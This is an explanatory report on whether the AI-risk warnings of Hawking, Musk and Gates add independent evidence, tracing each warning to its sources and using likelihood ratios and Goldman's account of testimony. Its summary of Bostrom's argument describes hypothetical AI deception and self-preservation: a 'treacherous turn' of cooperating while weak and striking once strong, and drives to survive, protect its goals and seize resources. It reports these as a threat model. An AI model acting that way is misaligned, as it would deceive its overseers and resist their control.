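# How much the AI warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates count as evidence

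## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the question they raise

In 2014 and 2015, three of the best-known people in science and technology publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Stephen Hawking was a theoretical physicist and probably Britain's most famous scientist. Elon Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Bill Gates had co-founded Microsoft and later turned to philanthropy. Hawking's warning appeared in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Musk's in a tweet, and Gates's in an answer to a question on Reddit.

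Much of what Hawking, Musk and Gates said was already in print. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller, and both Musk and Gates recommended it. The book synthesized existing ideas more than it introduced new ones. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), credited him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. One of those ideas dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the basic drives he expected any advanced AI to have. In this report, the *source argument* means the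 case for AI catastrophe in Bostrom's book, together with the earlier writing it builds on.

The source argument is that AI developers will probably, at some unknown date, build a machine that matches human ability in all areas. That machine could take over the work of improving itself, and its ability might then climb quickly to a level far beyond any human's, which Bostrom calls superintelligence. Its intelligence would not guarantee humane goals, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Whatever its final goal, the machine would have reason to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and gather resources, since these help achieve nearly any goal (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Its designers would struggle to specify a goal that people would want fulfilled literally. *Taking superintelligence seriously*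 (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine ordered to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Good behaviour in testing would not prove much either, because an AI might cooperate while it is weak and strike once it is strong. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn" in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He concludes that catastrophe is the likely default unless someone solves the problem of control first.

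The concern does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon or on machines coming to hate people. Luke Muehlhauser made both points in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that had worked on the problem for years. He argued that safety research should start early because it may take several decades, and that the end of humanity would be a side effect of a machine using every available resource for some other purpose.

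### Why famous names mattered

The subject had a poor reputation before 2014. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied it, and that serious academics kept away to avoid the association. He gave a similar account years later in The Spectator's *How can we be certain a machine isn't conscious?* (2022), saying that when he began his book, almost nobody was thinking about these issues except science fiction authors and "a couple of random people on the internet".

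Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, recalls in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post of May 2015, that when he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, most people told him to come back when anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". Over the next few years, he writes, Gates, Hawking and Musk announced that they were concerned, along with hundreds of other intellectuals, which met the sceptics' demand as they had stated it.

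The sceptics then raised a new objection, that a few academics and businesspeople might believe in the danger but real experts in the field did not. As examples, Alexander cited a Popular Science article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better" and another writer who had pointed out that none of the three men was an AI researcher. He answered with a list of eminent researchers who had taken the risk seriously, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

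Alexander was a partisan in this dispute, and he reports the first stage from memory and in paraphrase. Still, Bostrom remembers the same climate, and the headlines of 2015 support Alexander's account of the second stage. At each stage the two sides argued about who believed in the danger and what standing those people had. They hardly discussed whether an intelligence explosion is possible or whether designers could specify safe goals. The press had a similar bias. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a note recommending Alexander's post, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on the concerns of the same three public figures.

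### Two readings of the same three names

What should someone conclude on learning that Hawking, Musk and Gates are all worried about AI? Two answers circulated from the start, and one short article, *Bill Gates Also Worries Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* (Mack, 2015), contains both. Mack begins with Gates's reputation as an "all-around smart guy", which would seem to make his opinion worth considering when he sides with Hawking and Musk. A few paragraphs later, Mack refers readers to *Superintelligence*, which he takes to be "the primary foundation for much of the recent concern".

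The opening of Mack's article expresses what most people probably conclude on their own, that three able people considered a question and agreed, so there are three more reasons to believe the answer. BGR (2015), a technology news site, wrote that "plenty of the world's most brilliant people" shared the worry. The agreement does count for something, because any of the three could have objected and none did. A physicist, an engineer-entrepreneur and a software executive bring different habits of mind to a problem, and each had a reputation to lose by backing a foolish idea. Even if all three started from the same book, each may have gone through its reasoning and looked for flaws.

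Mack's closing recommendation suggests the opposite. If Bostrom's book is the foundation of the concern, then the public heard one argument four times, once from its author and three times from people who had picked it up from him or from one another. There are some signs of such borrowing. In his Reddit answer, reproduced in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, Gates names Musk as someone he agrees with. Khatchadourian writes that Hawking "echoed" the book's warning, although the word may mean only that the two warnings were similar. On this reading, the four warnings reported in the newspapers count as one reason for concern, and repetition makes that reason neither stronger nor weaker. The three men may still have been sincere, intelligent and right.

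The two readings need not apply equally to all three. Musk may have passed the argument on while Hawking worked it out for himself, or the reverse.

### The hypothesis, the argument and the crash

Two propositions are easy to confuse in this debate. *H* is the hypothesis that advanced AI poses a serious risk of a catastrophe humans could not control. *S* is the proposition that the source argument works, meaning that its premises are true and support H. If S is true, there is good reason to believe H, but H can be true even if S is false, because the danger might be real for reasons that Bostrom never thought of. An endorser, someone who publicly supports a claim or recommends a work that someone else originated, may be vouching for either proposition. Someone who says "I read the book and its reasoning holds" is vouching for S, and for H only through S. Someone who says "I have seen things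 in my own company's laboratories that frighten me" would be vouching for H directly.

H is also a claim about a *risk*, so a person can be sure of H and still expect things to turn out well. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists that Muehlhauser describes, respondents gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8 per cent and rated a good outcome much more likely. Many people would call an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe serious. Experts who expect AI to be beneficial therefore do not necessarily reject H.

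When Gates says that superintelligence is a concern and others treat his saying so as a reason to believe it, they rely on *testimony*: someone's statement that a thing is so, which other people take as a reason to believe it. Testimony is ordinary evidence, and its strength has an ordinary measure. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

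likelihood ratio = P(evidence | H) ÷ P(evidence | not H)

The updated odds of the hypothesis are the odds you gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio is 1 for any speaker, however impressive, who would have made the same statement whether or not it was true.

After a car crash, you want to know whether the blue car ran a red light. Before hearing from anyone, you think it as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A bystander then says that it did. If bystanders like her say so 80 per cent of the time when the car ran the light and 20 per cent of the time when it did not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 1, and the probability that the car ran the light rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

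Now a second person tells you that the blue car ran the light. If he saw the crash from the opposite corner and has not spoken to the first witness, his statement also has a ratio of 4. The odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But suppose he was at home during the crash and heard the story from the first witness, who is a friend. He repeats nine out of ten stories that she tells him, whether they are true or false. Once you have heard her, his statement has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the probability stays at 80 per cent even though two people have told you the same thing.

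The difference between the man on the corner and the friend is *conditional independence*. Two opinions are independent in this sense if, once you know whether H is true, learning one gives you no more information about the other. In symbols, P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H), and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Two good witnesses usually agree because the same event causes both reports, and that agreement is compatible with conditional independence. Conditional independence fails when the reports have a link that would remain even if you already knew what the car had done, such as a conversation over dinner.

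A third case falls between these two and may be the closest to the AI warnings. Suppose the friend knows how the traffic signals at that junction work, and would sometimes notice if the story could not be right. He repeats it nine times in ten when it is true, but only six times in ten when it is false. His word is then some evidence, with a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, even though he saw nothing.

| What you hear | Probability if the car ran the light | Probability if it did not | Combined ratio | Your belief, starting from 50% |
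|---|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| Two separate witnesses | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% |
| A witness and a friend who repeats her story | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4 | 80% |
| A witness and a friend who sometimes catches errors | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% |

The choice between readings can change the conclusion a great deal. A reader who knows the source argument might give H a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If each of the three endorsements is twice as likely when H is true as when it is false, and the three are conditionally independent of one another and of what the reader already knows, together they multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability of H to about 47 per cent. If the three men only passed on what Bostrom had written, the probability stays at 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and a ratio of 2 may be far too high or too low, but the men's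 statements are the same in both cases, so the gap between the results comes from the structure of the evidence.

### Attention and evidence

Whatever their value as evidence, the endorsements were very effective at getting people's attention. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* uses Musk's tweet to introduce an interview with Bostrom. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) still cites a 2014 warning from Hawking in its second paragraph, well before it gets to Bostrom.

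Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that passed it on to researchers as grants. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute each had a yearly budget of about $1 million, so the gift equalled about five years of their combined spending. Khatchadourian noticed that academics applied for the money instead of mocking Musk.

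Musk didn't have to be a good judge of AI to draw attention to the argument. He only needed an audience, and a footballer with no views on machine intelligence could have sold as many copies of the book. An endorsement makes a conclusion more probable only if the endorser would have been less likely to give it had the conclusion been false (a likelihood ratio above 1), and someone with ten followers can meet that condition.

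Whether the demand that Alexander remembers from 2007 was reasonable depends on whether the sceptics wanted a reason to read the argument or a way to decide whether H is true. Nobody can read every manuscript that predicts the end of the world, and a recommendation from Gates is a fair reason to read one. The reason need not be strong, because a few evenings of reading is a small commitment compared with the stakes that Bostrom describes. "Come back when someone famous believes it" is much harder to defend as a rule for deciding whether H is true, because the answer would then depend on who happens to persuade a celebrity.

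Attention can lead to evidence indirectly, because an argument that many people read meets more critics, and whether they find a flaw bears on S. This works only if the critics address the argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the main data in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on when human-level AI might arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he produced a survey of his own. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, replied that he had not addressed the source of the book's influence, its clear explanation of the problem. A person who read the book because of Musk's tweet can test that explanation directly. Whether Musk's opinion should count as further evidence depends on how he formed it.

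## Tracing each warning to its source

The public record shows roughly what Musk, Gates and Hawking each said, when he said it and whom he credited. Their statements differed in ways that the usual summary, that all three "warned about AI", leaves out. A person can assert H, say only that he is concerned, or recommend a book without saying whether he accepts its conclusion, and each man combined these differently.

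A person can also credit someone without having learned from him. Gates wrote that he agreed with Musk, but he may have held the same view before Musk said anything in public. A link between two people counts here as *documented* if one of them, or someone reporting on him, names the other, and as *inferred* if only dates, wording or shared membership suggest it.

### Musk was worried before the book came out

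Musk's debt to Bostrom is the easiest to find, because he announced it. On 3 August 2014, a few weeks after *Superintelligence* appeared, he tweeted "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom" and told his followers to be "super careful with AI", which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces this tweet and another from the same day. In the second, Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

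In the two tweets, Musk recommended a book, expressed worry and came close to asserting H, since most people would consider anything more dangerous than nuclear weapons a serious risk. But people also call books they half disagree with "worth reading", and Musk did not say whether he found the reasoning sound. He therefore vouched for H more clearly than for S.

Seven weeks earlier, Musk had voiced a similar worry without mentioning Bostrom. In a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, he explained why he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). He was not after a return and wanted "to just keep an eye on what's going on". According to BGR's *Elon Musk*, he thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there" and gave the film *The Terminator* as an example. Fortune (2017) quoted another line from the same interview: "There are some scary outcomes."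 These remarks express only concern, because a scary outcome can be possible without being likely enough to count as a serious risk.

Musk's investment in DeepMind came even earlier. Google bought the company in January 2014, so he had his stake, and presumably his reason for wanting one, at least six months before the book went on sale.

Musk's account of how his worry began is in *Complaint* (2024), which his lawyers filed that February when he sued OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found in 2015. They allege that he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2012, and that the two men talked at SpaceX's factory about the greatest threats facing society. Hassabis stressed the dangers of advancing AI, and Musk then became "increasingly concerned" that a superintelligent machine might threaten humanity. In 2013, the lawyers say, Musk argued heatedly about this with Larry Page,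 who ran Google. Page thought that if machines replaced people, it would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of favouring his own species. At the end of that year Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves, but failed.

Musk's lawyers wrote this account more than a decade after the events, and he had an interest in showing that his concern was old and sincere, because he was accusing OpenAI's other founders of exploiting it. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the conversation with Hassabis remains one side's allegation. But the CNBC interview supports the outline of the account, because Musk was already describing himself as a worried investor in DeepMind in June 2014, when he had no lawsuit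 to win.

The lawyers wrote that Musk's concerns "mirrored those raised before him" by Hawking and by Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had warned in a 2000 essay that the future might not need humans. They did not mention Bostrom in their account of how the worry arose. The order looks wrong for Hawking, whose best-known warnings began in the spring of 2014, a year or so after the alleged exchange with Page. By May 2025 a different law firm was acting for Musk, and its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) left out the words "before him". The firm wrote instead that Hawking "shared" Musk's concerns, as did Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Both sets of lawyers seem to have wanted to associate Musk with distinguished people, and neither version is good evidence that he learned anything from Hawking.

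This doesn't make Musk's concern independent of the source argument, which was circulating long before July 2014. Bostrom had already published papers on superintelligence, and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was on Alexander's list of researchers who took the danger seriously. The lawyers' summary is too short to show whether Hassabis gave Musk the source argument in conversation, two years before Musk recommended it in book form, or gave his own view as someone building the technology.

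There is better evidence of how reading changed the way Musk talked. In June he spoke of *The Terminator*. Geier (2014) reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* that by October Musk was worried about a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" was harmful to humanity. Recursive self-improvement is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, and a utility function is a mathematical statement of what a machine is trying to bring about. Both terms belong to the technical literature that Bostrom drew together. They describe a danger that comes from a badly chosen goal, whereas in the film a machine turns on its makers.

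The spam filter in Geier's headline looks borrowed too. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong had described a program that removes viruses from incoming email and, once superintelligent, concludes that killing everybody would solve the problem because nobody would send any more email. Pasick had quoted the example in his August article about Musk's tweet. Musk could have read it there, heard it in conversation, or thought of something similar himself, so the link is only inferred, though it is an odd example for two people to think of separately.

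The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that, besides Bostrom, Musk recommended *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a documentary film-maker. Barrat's argument about self-preservation and resources is much the same as the one Omohundro made in 2008, so this recommendation also traces back to Omohundro's earlier writing.

Later in October, Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" (Time, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, 2014). In 2015 he also attended a gathering with AI developers such as Hassabis, along with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom recalls that period in a podcast episode, *EP 7*. From then on, it is hard to separate what Musk had worked out himself from what he had heard from them. The most likely account of 2014 is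 that he was already uneasy about AI, probably in part because of his talk with Hassabis, and that Bostrom's book then helped him organize and express his concerns.

### Gates named Musk first and the book later

Gates gave his warning during a Reddit question-and-answer session, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates to 28 January 2015. A user called beastcoin asked him how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. According to Quartz, he replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong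 enough to be a concern". He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

Gates did not use the words "existential threat", which came from the question. He said twice that he was concerned, but did not give a probability or describe what might go wrong. He could have written the same reply whether he gave H a 2 per cent chance of being true or was certain of it. He mentioned no book, and the only person he named was Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book five months earlier and had just given $10 million for AI safety research.

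The warning may have passed from Bostrom to Musk to Gates, but the Reddit answer shows only that Gates agreed with Musk. Gates was not merely repeating Musk's tweets, because his answer added a timetable they didn't contain, in which useful automation comes first and the danger some decades later.

The book came up two months later, on 29 March 2015, when Gates and Musk appeared together at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Robin Li, who ran the search company Baidu, led the conversation, and Liu (2015) covered it for China Daily in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy and containing it safely is very difficult, and he wanted far more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. Gates said that his view of the risk was no different and that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*,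 according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Gates also asked of the people who dismissed the subject, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?", a line that Tegmark (2015) picked out in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*.

In 2015, Gates came closest to asserting H at Boao. Musk, sitting beside him, had just said that AI could be "catastrophically bad", and Gates declined to distance himself from that. But he was agreeing with Musk's statement in Musk's presence, and what Gates called a "huge challenge" is not necessarily a catastrophe.

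A year later Gates used the same words of agreement about a different danger. In March 2016 another Reddit user asked him whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. He replied that he shared their view that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence", this creates dangers "in terms of power and eventually control". He was describing how a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else. A firm in full command of its machines could do that without H being true, because H concerns a catastrophe that no human could control. Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* reported the exchange under a headline in which Gates simply agrees with Musk and Hawking about artificial intelligence. A reader counting endorsements of H from the headlines would have counted this one by mistake.

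Gates recommended Bostrom's book again on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology event, along with *The Master Algorithm*, an enthusiastic introduction to machine learning by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos argues that a single algorithm might one day derive all knowledge from data, and that inventing it would be among the greatest advances in the history of science. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reported that Gates called AI "the holy grail" of computer science and "the most exciting thing going on". Melinda Gates told the same audience that he had been carrying many AI books around in his bag, which is useful evidence that he was reading widely. Recommending Bostrom and Domingos together suggests that he thought the subject was important, but it doesn't commit him to either author's conclusion.

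In his 2023 essay *The Age of AI has begun*, excerpted in the forum post *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, Gates listed three books that had "shaped my own thinking" on the risks of AI: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *A Thousand Brains*, by the computer inventor and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins. He added that he did not agree with everything in them. This is the firmest link between Gates and Bostrom, because it describes influence, while Gates's earlier remarks expressed only agreement or recommendation. However, the essay came eight years after his famous Reddit answer and does not establish when he first read *Superintelligence*. In July 2023 he wrote that AI's future was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think", as Henshall (2023) reported in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*.

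His tone has since become much darker. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) quotes him calling for the risks to be "the world's top priority". Most of the dangers he lists, such as lost jobs, cyberattacks and biological threats, are not H. But the list includes systems that humans may struggle to control, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). This statement is fuller and more direct than anything he said in 2015, so it is not a guide to how strong his earlier remarks were.

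### Hawking's first warning came before the book

Hawking's first widely read warning, an article he wrote with three other scientists, appeared about three months before *Superintelligence*. That timing is evidence against the many accounts that describe him as having read the book and passed on its message. Khatchadourian's word "echoed" gives that impression, as do articles that list the three men together.

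Hawking wrote the article with Stuart Russell, the AI researcher and textbook author; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Frank Wilczek, another MIT physicist and a Nobel laureate. An early version ran in the Huffington Post in April 2014, and the blogger Eugene Wei had quoted it by 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*, which names all four authors. The better-known version appeared in The Independent on 1 May (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014, *Stephen Hawking*). The newspaper's headline attributed the whole article to Hawking, which is probably why people remember it as his alone.

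The four authors begin with a new film, *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a superintelligent machine, and argue that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They warn that armies may soon use weapons that select their own targets, and that AI may later bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. Further ahead, they see no fundamental limit to what AI could do, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain does. They write that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. In their view, the short-term impact depends on who controls AI, while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Gates's worry of March 2016 concerns the short-term question, and H concerns the long-term one. The article therefore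 asserts that H might be true, and gives reasons.

The article credits two earlier writers for the idea of an explosive change. I. J. Good based his intelligence explosion on the point that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for this event in the 1990s. The article names neither Bostrom nor his book. One of its authors could have seen a draft, since academics often circulate their manuscripts, but the text can be explained without that because Good's and Vinge's work was already public.

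Readers can't tell from a joint article who contributed what. Three of the four authors were physicists, so the line about particles, which sounds like a physicist's, may not be Hawking's. He may have written much of the text or approved someone else's draft, and the second would be weaker evidence of his own thinking.

Hawking made his next famous statement alone. In December 2014 he told the BBC, "Full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", which Scientific American quotes in its account of the warnings. That sentence contains no argument. By then the book had been out for five months, so he could have read it.

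The best record of Hawking's views on AI, and of where he got them, is a set of written answers he gave on Reddit. The session opened for questions on 27 July 2015, according to *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015), and the answers followed in October. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answers about AI. Hawking's main point is that the danger lies in an AI's competence, not in malice. A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compares humanity to ants whose anthill stands on land that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, is about to flood for a hydroelectric project.

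He argues that a mind can exceed the intelligence of whatever produced it, since humans evolved from less intelligent apes. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, he says, an intelligence explosion may leave machines further ahead of humans than humans are ahead of snails. A designed AI can in principle have any goals. But "as emphasized by Steve Omohundro", it will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, and it may take those resources from people.

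The intelligence explosion Good described would not by itself hurt anyone, because a machine could become immensely intelligent and remain harmless. Omohundro gave a reason to expect conflict even if nobody built a hostile machine. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis builds on the same idea, and his orthogonality thesis is very close to Hawking's remark that a designed AI can have any goals. Hawking's answers therefore contain much of the central reasoning of Bostrom's book, though Hawking credits an earlier author.

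One questioner also asked Hawking for two books that everyone should read, and he named none. Neither the 2014 article nor these answers mention Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He may have praised it in some interview or lecture, but anyone who claims that he got his views from it needs a source other than these texts.

The correction matters less than it first seems, because the source argument includes the earlier writing as well as the book, and Hawking drew on that writing openly. It is more accurate to say that he and Bostrom both read Good and Omohundro than that he learned the argument from Bostrom. Whether a shared source cancels an endorsement is a separate question. Hawking also came closer than the other two to vouching for the source argument. Musk and Gates recommended the book but said little in public about its reasoning. Hawking restated the reasoning step by step as something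 he accepted, without mentioning the book. He was more cautious than Gates about timing, and told his questioners not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes.

### The institutes behind the warnings

The texts show only some of the connections, because several of these people belonged to the same few organisations. Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) when their article came out. Bostrom was on the board too, so three of the article's four authors were formally connected to him before his book appeared. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), which reported Musk's tweet, called him a "CSER board member".

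Their article contains a more direct link. They complain that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes does serious research on the danger, and they name four: the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. So they knew of Bostrom's institute and thought well enough of its work to name it. They were also recommending their own organisations. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute that year, and Hawking joined its scientific advisory board. The Independent's notes about the authors list their university posts, books and prizes, but not their ties to the institutes they praise. A reader in May 2014 would have seen four eminent outsiders pointing to a neglected field, although three of them were already advising an organisation in it.

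These connections make it likely, but do not prove, that Hawking encountered Bostrom's ideas in some form before he wrote about AI. Advisory boards often recruit people more for their fame than for regular advice, and a member may never read what the others publish. Tegmark is a more likely source than any committee, since he wrote the article with Hawking and brought him into the Future of Life Institute's circle.

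Scientific American goes further and describes Gates, Hawking and Musk as all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. If that were right, all three warnings would trace back to one organiser. This account fits Hawking fairly well but not Musk, who held his stake in DeepMind before Google bought the company in January 2014, while Tegmark founded his institute during that year. The evidence for Gates is thin. At Boao he called the institute's research programme "absolutely fantastic", but in January he had credited Musk, not Tegmark.

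The institute's open letter of January 2015 has caused a similar confusion. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and Hawking, Musk and Bostrom all signed it. Quartz's article on Gates's two books credits Musk with writing the letter, though he was one of many signatories, and notes that Gates had not signed. Signing a request for research is weak evidence that the signatory accepts H, since a person might want the research to find out whether H is true.

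The institutes in turn publicised the endorsements. After Boao, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that Gates had discussed its research and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. The Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute posted notices of the same conversation. A person who followed all three would have heard about one remark three times, each time from an organisation with ties to the argument Gates was endorsing.

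### Who drew on whom

| Source | Who may have drawn on it | Evidence | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Omohundro | Bostrom | His book synthesises their ideas with others | Documented |
| Good and Vinge | Hawking and his three co-authors | The article of spring 2014 credits both | Documented |
| Omohundro | Hawking | His Reddit answers of October 2015 credit him | Documented |
| Bostrom's institute | Hawking | The 2014 article names it; Hawking and Bostrom both held positions at the Cambridge centre | Contact documented, borrowing inferred |
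| *Superintelligence* | Hawking | The 2014 article came out first; the Reddit answers do not mention the book | No record found |
| Hassabis | Musk | Musk's lawyers describe a conversation in 2012 | Documented by Musk's side only |
| *Superintelligence* | Musk | He recommended it in August 2014 and used its vocabulary by October | Documented, but his worry is older |
| Barrat's *Our Final Invention* | Musk | He recommended it in 2014 | Recommendation documented, influence inferred |
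| Armstrong's email example | Musk | He used a similar example two months after Pasick quoted it | Inferred |
| Hawking | Musk | Musk's lawyers put Hawking's concerns first in 2024 and dropped the claim in 2025 | Doubtful |
| Musk | Gates | Gates named him in January and March 2015 | Agreement documented, borrowing inferred |
| *Superintelligence* | Gates | He recommended it in 2015 and 2016, and in 2023 said that it had shaped his thinking | Documented, but not for January 2015 |
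| Hawking | Gates | Gates named him in March 2016, on the power of those who control AI | Agreement documented, but not on H |

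## Testing whether a second voice adds evidence

Hawking credited Omohundro and Gates named Musk, but those links alone don't show whether Hawking's or Gates's opinion counts as further evidence. Someone can judge an idea well after learning it from another person, and two people can make the same mistake without ever having met. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives a test that applies whatever the connection between two people. He asks how a novice, who cannot judge a technical question directly, should choose between experts who disagree. One obvious method is to count each side's supporters, so Goldman asks when extra supporters make a view more credible.

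### The derivation

Suppose you learn that X believes H, and then that Y believes it too. X might be Bostrom and Y might be Gates. X's belief on its own has the likelihood ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

and the two beliefs together have the ratio

P(X and Y both believe H | H is true) ÷ P(X and Y both believe H | H is false)

If a second believer always added something, the second ratio would always be larger than the first. Goldman shows that it is not. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. So if H is true, the probability that both people believe it is P(X believes H | H is true) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true). The same rule applies if H is false. Dividing one product by the other gives

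combined ratio = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

where X and Y now stand for "X believes H" and "Y believes H". The first bracket is the ratio that X had alone, so the second bracket contains everything that Y adds. Y's agreement raises the probability of H only if the second bracket is greater than 1, which means that

P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, not H)

Among cases in which X believes H, Y's agreement counts in favour of H if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

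Y's overall accuracy does not enter the calculation. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right nine times in ten, so is each follower, and a novice who checked their records would think them all excellent judges. But each follower is certain to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong. The second bracket is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and once you have counted the guru's opinion, a thousand followers do not change the odds. The same is true of a rumour you hear from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

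The two halves of the second bracket still cancel if Y agrees with X only 80 per cent of the time, or only 40 per cent, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. The friend who repeated nine in ten of the witness's stories about the car crash was one. Gates wrote in 2023 that he did not agree with everything in the three books that had shaped his thinking about AI risk. That shows he did not follow Bostrom slavishly, but to rule out his being a non-discriminating reflector, we would need some reason to think he was more likely to disagree where Bostrom was wrong.

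The second bracket can even be less than 1. A person who loves startling stories may pass on false ones more readily than true ones, because the false ones are more startling. His agreement should then make you slightly less confident that the story is true.

### How a second believer can earn extra weight

Goldman describes two ways Y's agreement can satisfy the condition. Y may reach the belief without relying on X at all, as a second eyewitness does, or a second laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or Y may rely partly on X, by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, and agreeing only after finding that they fail. Either way, Y could have avoided a mistake that X made.

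Hawking's Reddit answers look more like the work of such a critic than Musk's tweet does, because Hawking explained the reasoning he accepted. But a person can restate an argument without having looked for objections to it, and how well a famous non-specialist checks an argument is a separate question.

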